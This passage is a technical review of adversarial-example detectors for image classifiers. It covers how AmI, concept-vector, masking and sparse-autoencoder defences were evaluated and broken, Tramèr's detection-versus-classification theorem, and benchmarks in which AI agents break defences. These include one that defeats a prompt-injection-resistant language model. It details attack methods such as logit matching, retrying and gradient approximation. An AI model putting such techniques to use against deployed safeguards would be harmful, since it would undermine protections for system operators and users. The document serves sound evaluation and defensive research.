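The attack works only if gradient descent can measure how a change in the image affects the steered network. Most of the steering should allow this. The strengthening and weakening formulas are smooth, except at the few points where a unit crosses the witnesses' mean or a different witness becomes the least active. Cropping a map and stretching it back is linear, so the attacker can treat it as one more layer. Carlini and Wagner attacked a blur-based detector this way, and the attack needed no more distortion than before.

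Layers with few witnesses are harder to handle because a tiny change in the image can change the steering multipliers a lot, and the gradients may then be huge and point in useless directions. An evaluator could compute the multipliers exactly in the forward pass but hold them constant when computing the gradient. This should be a good approximation at the default $\beta$, because most witness multipliers vary so little there.

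There is also a way to avoid choosing a margin. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph $x^*$ of another person that AmI accepts, then alters $x$ until both networks' logits match those for $x^*$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|Z(x') - Z(x^*)\|_2^2 + \|Z_s(x') - Z_s(x^*)\|_2^2,$$

within the same limit on pixel changes. AmI's verdict depends only on which logit is highest in each network, so a close enough match gets the same verdict as the ordinary photograph.

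Tramèr and colleagues used this idea against Roth and colleagues' detector, which adds noise to an image and measures how the logits shift. Standard attacks had produced images that were either less or more resistant to noise than ordinary ones, and the detector could detect both. Tramèr and colleagues matched the altered image's logits to those of an ordinary image from another class, which gave it a similar resistance and lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%. When they also accounted for the detector's random noise, the accuracy fell to zero.

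### Checks for an evaluator

An evaluation should begin by stating a threat model, which AmI lacked. For a face recognition system, the threat model should specify whether the attacker must pass as a particular person or only be misidentified, how much the image may change, whether the attacker has the networks and the list of witnesses, and how many submissions the operator allows. Without these details, two researchers can disagree about a detector and both be right because they assume different attackers, as Tao and colleagues and Carlini may have done.

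The evaluator should then raise $\kappa$ and repeat the attacks, because a detector that catches low-confidence examples can still miss high-confidence ones. The blurring detector that Carlini and Wagner tested removed 80% of low-confidence examples. High-confidence examples survived the blur, but with three times the distortion.

Attacking one copy of a detector and testing the resulting images on another shows whether secrecy protects the detector. Carlini and Wagner did this with two copies trained on separate halves of MNIST. Low-confidence examples also fooled the second copy 84% of the time, and high-confidence examples did so 98% of the time with 28% more distortion. An evaluator of AmI could extract a second set of witness neurons from ten different base images, attack the detector that uses them, and test the resulting images on the original detector.

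An attack also needs enough steps to converge. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a defence that combines several networks trained to give different outputs. Its designers had tested it with 10 steps of PGD, each a tenth of the permitted change.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' version, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
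| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Each row adds to the one before. The first three changes involve no new idea, and they removed most of the apparent protection.

Another simple check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker allowed to change an image completely can replace it with an ordinary photograph of someone else, so an unlimited attack should nearly always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack has a fault. Tramèr and colleagues applied this reasoning to a speech recognition defence whose designers had tried three adaptive attacks. None succeeded every time, even without a limit, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the evaluation was flawed.

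That defence also closely resembles AmI. The defence transcribes a whole recording and its first part separately, then flags the recording if the two transcriptions are inconsistent. Like the defence's designers, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a loss that covered both transcriptions, but they corrected how it calculated the text expected for the first part. With that and some smaller fixes, the attack always succeeded. The median perturbation size was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

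Finally, the evaluator should find out why any remaining attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner describe a detector that looked for unusual statistical patterns in MNIST images. It worked only because ordinary MNIST digits have black borders and attacks had left faint marks there. An attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. A failed attack on AmI would be evidence of robustness only if it failed because it found no image within the perturbation limit that both networks misidentify, and not because it ran out of steps or received poor gradients.

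Standard software helps with part of this work. Researchers still use the checklist in the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the guide and, in response, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that each attack has run for long enough.

AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors. To use it on AmI, a tester would first have to write the two networks and the decision rule as one function. Tramèr and colleagues also found that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely.

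### Other detectors that failed

AmI's failure was typical. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, and six were much less effective than people had believed, even against an oblivious attack. Against adaptive attacks, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One detector, like AmI, used activations from the classifier's hidden layers. It was a second network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. An adaptive attack then defeated it completely. The average $L_2$ distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. Reading hidden units therefore gave this detector no lasting advantage, although, unlike AmI,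 it learned its own signals instead of using units with human labels.

The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. It raised the necessary distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, although people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner attribute the detector's resistance to its randomness, which forces the attacker to find an image that works on networks the attacker hasn't seen. AmI lacks this protection because its steered network always treats a given image the same way.

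Many of these early designers had never tried to attack their own detectors. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and got past every one. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

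Poorly designed tests were the main problem. Defence designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or built a complicated loss that gradient descent could not optimise, whereas the successful attacks were simpler.

The detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* assumes that no adversarial image can both resist random noise and lie near a decision boundary. Its designers tested it with an attack whose loss had four weighted terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial image, then searched the line between it and the original image for a point with both properties. The detector flagged none of the resulting images, and accuracy fell below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

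This record is good reason to doubt a new detector that has been tested only against fixed attacks. It doesn't prove that all detectors fail, since researchers tend to choose defences they expect to be able to break. Tramèr and colleagues also say that some of the techniques, in another form, may improve robustness.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Florian Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that flagging an adversarial image is nearly as hard as labelling it correctly, at least if computing time doesn't matter.

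Suppose a detector is robust on an image $x$ up to a distance $\varepsilon$. This means that it accepts $x$ with the correct label, and for every altered image within $\varepsilon$ it either gives the correct label or flags the image. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that always gives the right label up to a distance of $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

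1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it flags the image, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search can't come up empty, because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead. But

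$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so $x'$ is still within the range where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Its label must therefore be correct. The same relationship holds for codes that protect messages from errors, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this classifier on a real network, because searching every image within $\varepsilon/2$ would take far too long. Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote the paper, the best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better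 than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned this.

One can object that a slow classifier might well outperform a fast one, so the implied result need not be surprising. Tramèr replies that no one knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier more robust, and that the main limit seems to be the amount of training data. The construction needs no more data than the detector. Unlike the theorem, this reply depends on the evidence of the time and could change.

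AmI's 94% average covers seven particular attacks, so the theorem, which concerns every possible image within a given distance, doesn't apply to it directly. But a designer who treats the average as a measure of security is claiming that AmI catches almost every misleading image within 0.01, including those that no known attack finds. By the theorem, this would imply a face recogniser with comparable protection up to 0.005. Carlini's test shows that AmI falls far short of this standard.

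### AI agents that break defences

Until recently, a proper adaptive test required an expert to study the defence and design an attack. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more effectively than people do. Both claims can be right, because a person had to decide what kind of image the algorithm should search for.

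Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could take over the person's part. They collected 51 working implementations of image defences from published research and added 24 simplified ones from a course on the subject. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeded if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The agent followed four steps that also suit a human evaluator:

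1. Run the defended model on an image and get probabilities as output.
2. Make the whole calculation differentiable.
3. Take a single FGSM step to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

On the research code, the best agent completed the first step for 31 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It failed most often at the first step, in many cases because it couldn't convert complicated preprocessing. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow. AmI's original code, written in Caffe, might have caused similar trouble.

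The published version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4, the best single model on the research code, broke 30% of those defences. All the agents together broke 37%, compared with 87% of the simplified defences. These models are more than a year old, so the rates probably understate what current agents can do.

Results from 2026 support the same view, though they concern language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents given more than 30 existing attack methods and a fixed amount of computation designed new attacks. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads), the best new method succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence.

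*AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero. An automated attack that adapted to each defence succeeded more often against four of them. The fifth, Progent, held up, so a defence can withstand a strong adaptive test.

AmI would suit an automated test because success is easy to verify. A short program can check that the agent's image is within the permitted distance and that both networks identify it as the same wrong person. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, since an agent may give up because of old code or bad gradients. The evaluator would have to read the agent's record to find out where it got stuck.

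## Other defences that use concept-labelled units or directions

AmI can only flag an image as adversarial, whereas Kulkarni and Weng used labelled units to correct the prediction. They had found that successful attacks lower the activations of units important to the true class and raise those of units important to the wrong one. Their defence tries to limit this shift by switching off every unit that isn't important to the predicted class. Other researchers have replaced single units with directions, which combine many units, or with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

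### Masking units by class

The defence acts on one layer near the output. Before using it, the designer ranks the layer's units separately for each class, and there are two ways to do this. Leave-one-out ranking switches off one unit at a time and measures how much the class's logit falls on images of that class:

$$\Delta_c^{[j]} = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,y=c}\left[Z_c(x) - Z_c^{[j]}(x)\right],$$

where $Z_c^{[j]}$ is the logit of class $c$ with unit $j$ switched off. The alternative is to run CLIP-Dissect with the class names as its word list and rank the units by how well they match each name. For 512 units, this takes about 2 minutes, compared with 28 for leave-one-out ranking.

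The designer then builds a mask $m$, in which $m_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is among the $k$ most important to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Kulkarni and Weng kept 50 of 512 or 640 units on CIFAR-10 and 750 of 2,048 on ImageNet. For a new image $x$, the defence takes three steps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise $v$ to the image and run the whole network on it. The noise has a standard deviation of half the largest change an attacker may make to a pixel.
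2. Divide the logits by a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01 and apply softmax, which gives $\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x+v)/\tau)$.
3. Run the original image, without noise, as far as the chosen layer. Multiply the layer's activations $A(x)$ by the mask and pass the result through the remaining layers $h$:

$$\text{final prediction} = h\left(m\hat{y} \cdot A(x)\right).$$

Because the temperature is low, $m\hat{y}$ is in practice nearly always the mask of a single class. Dividing the logits by the temperature turns a lead of 0.1 between two classes into a lead of 10, so the leading class gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other.

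Kulkarni and Weng used this weighted mask instead of picking the top class so that gradients could flow through both passes and an attacker could use them. But with a lead of 1, the gradient through the mask is around $10^{-42}$, which is effectively zero. An attacker targeting the whole defence therefore gets little information about how to change the first prediction, but still gets useful gradients from the second pass.

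If the first prediction is wrong, the mask keeps the units of the wrong class, and the second pass will usually repeat the mistake. The noise is meant to prevent this by disrupting perturbations that an attacker designed for the network without noise.

### Gains under nine attacks

Kulkarni and Weng tested the defence with nine attacks and counted an image as correct only if the defended network labelled it correctly under every attack. Three attacks target the defended network directly: AutoAttack, RayS (a search that uses only the predicted labels) and a version of PGD that averages gradients over 20 draws of the noise. For the other six, they generated the adversarial images on the undefended network and then tested them on the defended one.

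The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this ensemble, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. All six networks had already undergone adversarial training.

| Network and training method | No defence | CLIP-Dissect ranking | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, NuAT | 50.54% | 51.58% | 52.19% |
| ResNet-18, OAAT | 51.01% | 52.35% | 52.30% |
| ResNet-18, DAJAT | 52.45% | 53.36% | 53.34% |
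| WideResNet, NuAT | 54.72% | 56.38% | 56.40% |
| WideResNet, TRADES-AWP | 56.12% | 57.46% | 57.88% |
| WideResNet, DAJAT | 57.72% | 59.22% | 59.41% |

The gains ranged from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains were between 0.6 and 3.0 points. On ImageNet, they were 0.6 to 0.9 points, and the CLIP-Dissect ranking lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more (1.3 and 1.6 points) than it raised accuracy under attack. Leave-one-out ranking caused no such loss.

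Adversarial training provides nearly all the protection. The defence would probably do little for a network without it, because an attack on such a network usually produces a very confident wrong answer. Roth and colleagues found that noise rarely restores the true class as the top prediction in such cases, so the mask would keep the wrong units.

The gains are small, but they look better when compared with three earlier defences that also operate only at test time. Kulkarni and Weng tested all of them on the TRADES-AWP network.

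| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Hedge Defense | 68.61% | 55.72% |
| SODEF | 64.46% | 56.05% |
| Anti-adversary (CAAA) | 75.74% | 56.11% |
| Masking, leave-one-out | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Anti-adversary, which alters each image to reinforce the network's initial prediction, seemed to add almost 20 points, but the whole gain disappeared when the attacker ignored the defence and attacked the underlying network.

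### What the controls show

Kulkarni and Weng also removed parts of their own defence, again on the TRADES-AWP network.

| Mask | Noise in the first pass | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one pass | no | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| None, one pass | yes | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| None, two passes | no | 56.15% | 56.12% |
| 50 random units per class | yes | 56.20% | 56.15% |
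| Top 50 by CLIP-Dissect | no | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| Top 50 by CLIP-Dissect | yes | 60.26% | 57.46% |
| Top 50 by leave-one-out | no | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Top 50 by leave-one-out | yes | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Neither noise alone nor a second pass helps. Random masks don't help either, so the choice of units matters. Tao and colleagues' evaluation of AmI lacks this random-mask control.

The random masks kept only 50 of the layer's 640 units for each class, yet accuracy on ordinary images was surprisingly close to the full network's (85.33% compared with 85.36%). Information about a class seems to be spread so widely through this layer that almost any 50 units are enough to confirm a prediction. The units chosen by the ranking are therefore not the only ones that can recognise a class.

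Without noise, the CLIP-Dissect mask gained 2.8 points under AutoAttack and nothing under the ensemble. An attacker can submit an image that fools the undefended network, because the first pass then makes the same mistake. The gain under AutoAttack meant only that misleading images were harder to find in the defended network, not that there were fewer of them.

None of the nine attacks in the ensemble finds misleading images on the noisy network with no mask and then submits them to the full defence, because six ignore the noise and three target the complete defence. In the same table, AutoAttack brought the noisy network with no mask down to 56.19%, so the noise did not stop it from finding such images. If an attacker submitted them to the full defence, the first pass would probably be wrong again and much of the remaining gain might vanish. The defence draws new noise each time, so the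 attacker should look for an image that fools the first pass under many draws.

Noise can also make an attack fail without making a network more robust, as happened with RayS. RayS reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 85.36% to 61.68%, but reduced accuracy with the leave-one-out mask only from 85.17% to 85.03%. The attack searches by checking where the label changes, and random noise makes those checks unreliable near a boundary. The result counted the worst of nine attacks, so this failure did not inflate it.

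### Concepts as directions

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) showed that a direction in a layer's activations, called a concept activation vector, can represent a concept. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the striped examples and has length 1. A single unit is the special case in which all entries of $v_C$ but one are zero.

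The vector can then be used to measure how a class depends on the concept. If $h_k$ computes the logit of class $k$ from the layer's activations $f(x)$, the sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

With two units, a gradient of (3, −1) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit. Sensitivity does not measure whether the image contains stripes, so an image without them can have a high sensitivity if adding them would raise the "zebra" logit.

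The method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Its score is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. Any set of pictures produces a vector, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5.

In an appendix, they used single-step FGSM to make a network classify near-random noise and ordinary photographs of other things as zebras. The concept scores for both kinds of image differed from those of real zebras. They suggested recording the usual distribution of scores for each class and raising an alert when the scores of suspicious images depart from it, but doubted that this would be enough for a defence. They reported no detection rate. The score describes a set of images, so it can't be used directly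 to judge a single image.

### A detector for single images

*Interpretable Adversarial Example Detection via High-Level Concept Activation Vector* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to single images by using the sensitivities themselves. A program cuts photographs of a class into patches, groups patches that produce similar activations, and trains concept vectors for each group. Nobody names the concepts, but a person looking at the groups may recognise some, such as the wheels of a minibus.

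For a new image, the detector computes the predicted class's sensitivity to every concept vector and passes these sensitivities to a linear classifier. Li and colleagues trained one such classifier for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each class had 800 ordinary images and 800 adversarial ones, made with eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

| Network | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy for a class | Average detection rate |
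|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 89.3% | 95.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 95.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| ResNet34 | 98.0% | 91.4% | 96.1% |

These figures imply almost no false alarms. With equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, missing 4.2% of the adversarial ones lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, which accounts for GoogLeNet's entire shortfall from 100%. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two networks.

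This clean result may come from how Li and colleagues arranged the data. They appear to have grouped adversarial images by the class of the original photograph and kept only successful attacks. If so, the network labelled every ordinary image in the minibus group "minibus" and every adversarial one something else. Sensitivities depend on the predicted class, so the linear classifier could separate the two just by learning to recognise the gradient for "minibus".

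Anyone who knew that the original photograph showed a minibus could detect all these attacks by reading the predicted label. A deployed detector doesn't have this information. A fairer test would group images by predicted class, so that the detector has to separate real minibuses from everything else that the network classifies as a minibus.

Li and colleagues also trained and tested the detector on the same eight attacks, and their Carlini–Wagner examples were low-confidence ($\kappa = 0$). They did not test an adaptive attacker. Simply retrying might defeat the detector, as it did when Carlini attacked AmI. At a detection rate of 95.8%, an attacker whose tries were independent would have an even chance of success by the 17th image.

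A direct search would be harder to set up, because the detector uses gradients and the attacker would need to know how those gradients change with the image. In a ReLU network, the gradients mostly change in jumps, so the attacker would probably have to replace ReLU with a smooth function during the search.

### Directions with the wrong name

A direction may not represent the concept it is named after, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes*. They trained a classifier to detect a concept such as "horse", collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses, and trained a new classifier with only those pictures as positive examples.

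They repeated this for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet50. On the real concepts, the new classifiers were right 74% of the time and the standard ones 81%, while guessing would score 50%. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of a standard "horse" direction may therefore represent things that often appear with horses. A detector that uses it could report a change in "horse" when only the background has changed.

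The direction also depends on the pictures chosen to represent everything else, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, point out. The dependence is easiest to see in a version of the method that subtracts one average from another:

$$w = \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2} x_i^{(2)} - \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1} x_i^{(1)},$$

where $x^{(2)}$ are the activations for concept examples and $x^{(1)}$ those for non-concept examples. Suppose the concept examples average (3, 2). If the other pictures average (1, 2), the vector is (2, 0), but if they average (3, 1), it is (0, 1). The same concept examples have produced two directions at right angles. Collecting more pictures reduces random variation in the vector, but doesn't remove its dependence on what kind of pictures they are.

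Schnoor and colleagues attacked TCAV by searching for a vector that pushed the sensitivities of selected classes above or below zero. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this moved the sensitivities of three classes as intended. The search altered the vector directly, so the result doesn't show that someone could produce the same vector with a plausible set of photographs. They did not attack a detector. Brown's *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2023) had earlier attacked concept-based tools, which rely on examples that a user supplies.

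Such manipulation requires access to the process of building the detector, as did altering the probing images to change network dissection's labels. Someone who only submits images to a finished system doesn't have this access.

### Named features in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders usually learn features without concept labels, so researchers must interpret the features afterwards. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves some features for concepts chosen in advance, such as "beard" or "eyes". A vision-language model labels which concepts are present in each training image, and a segmentation model outlines them. The autoencoder learns to predict each concept's presence and location from a layer's activations. The remaining features can capture what the named ones miss.

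Ding and colleagues give each concept a score between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the layer represents the concept. Their detector computes the entropy of these scores and flags an image if the entropy is above a threshold. Scores near 0.5 add the most entropy, so high entropy means that many concepts are ambiguous.

| Images | Network | Area under ROC curve | Best of six earlier methods |
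|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Vision transformer | 0.974 | 0.901 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 0.948 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.869 | 0.828 |

All these results are for FGSM, so the ranking may not hold for other attacks. Feature squeezing, one of the six earlier methods, scored only between 0.475 and 0.622, but it was already weak against FGSM on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues report no adaptive test, and they meant detection mainly to check that the scores reflect what happens inside the network.

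Attacks didn't always raise the entropy. In two early layers of the vision transformer on ImageNet, it fell from 0.225 to 0.171 and from 0.210 to 0.170, so the detector's threshold rule would tend to flag clean images instead of attacked ones there. In the ResNet-18 layer used for detection, the average on ImageNet rose only from 0.185 to 0.186. That is hard to reconcile with an area under the curve of 0.869, unless the scores cluster very tightly or clean and attacked images have very different score distributions.

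High entropy can also indicate an ordinary mistake. In the layer used for detection in the CelebA ResNet-18, average entropy was 0.277 for ordinary images that the network classified correctly, 0.307 for those it misclassified, and 0.315 for adversarial images. A threshold that caught most attacks would probably also flag many ordinary misclassified images.

Ding and colleagues also used the concept scores to choose which layer to retrain. They measured how much FGSM changed the scores in each layer, then fine-tuned one layer at a time on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. For the CelebA ResNet-18, retraining the layer whose scores had changed most raised accuracy on adversarial images from 39.8% to 68.1%. Retraining the layer whose scores had changed least raised it to 55.5%, and retraining every layer raised it to 80.5%. The scores helped to find a layer worth retraining, at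 least for an attack used in the retraining.

### Attacks that keep concepts consistent

Several detectors rely on a mismatch between an image's concepts and its predicted class. UnMask, for example, flags an image classified as a bird if it shows wheels and a saddle. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that an attacker can avoid such mismatches.

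They attached linear classifiers to the hidden layers of trained networks to detect concepts such as "red" and "octagonal", then wrote rules connecting the concepts to classes. For example, a traffic sign should be a stop sign exactly when it is red and octagonal and has the stop symbol. To make the rules differentiable, they replaced "and" with the smaller of two scores, so scores of 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal" give "red and octagonal" a score of 0.8. PGD can then search for an image that breaks a rule, just as it searches for one that changes a label.

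They mainly wanted to improve adversarial training, and they measured classification after retraining rather than detection. Networks retrained on rule-breaking images did about as well on ordinary images as networks retrained on standard PGD images, but usually did worse on new PGD images. One small convolutional network for traffic signs scored 0.788 out of 1 after training on rule-breaking images and 0.935 after training on PGD images.

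In a comparison experiment, Dankworth and colleagues reversed the search so that it made images obey the rules more closely. On average, the resulting images satisfied more rules than the original photographs did, yet misclassification rates ranged from 87% to 100% across the five traffic-sign networks and from 17% to 97% across the five digit networks. A detector that relies on attacks making concepts less consistent could miss such images.

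This experiment did not test a detector, and three features weaken its evidence. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the limit in Kulkarni and Weng's CIFAR-10 tests. Rule compliance was an average, so the images that fooled a network were not necessarily the ones that satisfied the rules. A rule of the form "if these concepts are present, the sign belongs to this class" also counts as satisfied whenever one of the concepts is not detected. This could happen often, because the symbol classifiers were poor. In the traffic-sign networks they scored 0.22 to 0.65 on average, compared with at least 0.98 for shapes and colours.

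The concept images were well designed. Dankworth and colleagues generated signs with unrealistic combinations of features, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign, so that a classifier for "octagonal" could not succeed by recognising the word "STOP". This addresses the problem that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found with ordinary photographs, where concepts appear with their usual surroundings.

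### Labels, comparisons and attackers

| Method | What has a label | What the method compares | Attackers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmI | Single units, by facial feature | The people named by two networks | Oblivious attacks, then Carlini's retrying |
| Masking (Kulkarni and Weng) | Single units, by class | Nothing; a masked second pass gives the answer | Nine attacks, some of them adaptive |
| TCAV alert (Kim and colleagues) | Directions, from a user's examples | A set's concept scores with those usual for the class | FGSM |
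| Single-image detector (Li and colleagues) | Directions, from unnamed groups of patches | An image's sensitivities with those of training images | Eight oblivious attacks |
| Concept-SAE (Ding and colleagues) | Autoencoder features, by named concept | The entropy of concept scores with a threshold | FGSM |
| Rule attacks (Dankworth and colleagues) | Directions, by shape, colour or symbol | Concepts with the predicted class | Not a detector; the method is itself an attack |

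The largest reported successes come from the weakest tests. Detection rates above 90% and areas under the curve above 0.9 were measured against attackers who ignored the detector. The masking defence, the only one in the table whose designers tried to defeat it, gained less than two points on CIFAR-10. These numbers measure different things, since a detector only has to flag an adversarial image, while the masking defence must label it correctly. But the masking defence also seemed to gain more before its designers tried attacks that avoided it.

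Kulkarni and Weng were also the only ones to replace their chosen units with random ones. The same control would be easy to run on Li and colleagues' detector by substituting random directions for the concept vectors, retraining the linear classifiers and measuring accuracy again, with images grouped by predicted class. On the same attacks, a detector that uses concepts should also have to beat one that doesn't, such as Dong and colleagues' detector, which uses whole-layer activations.
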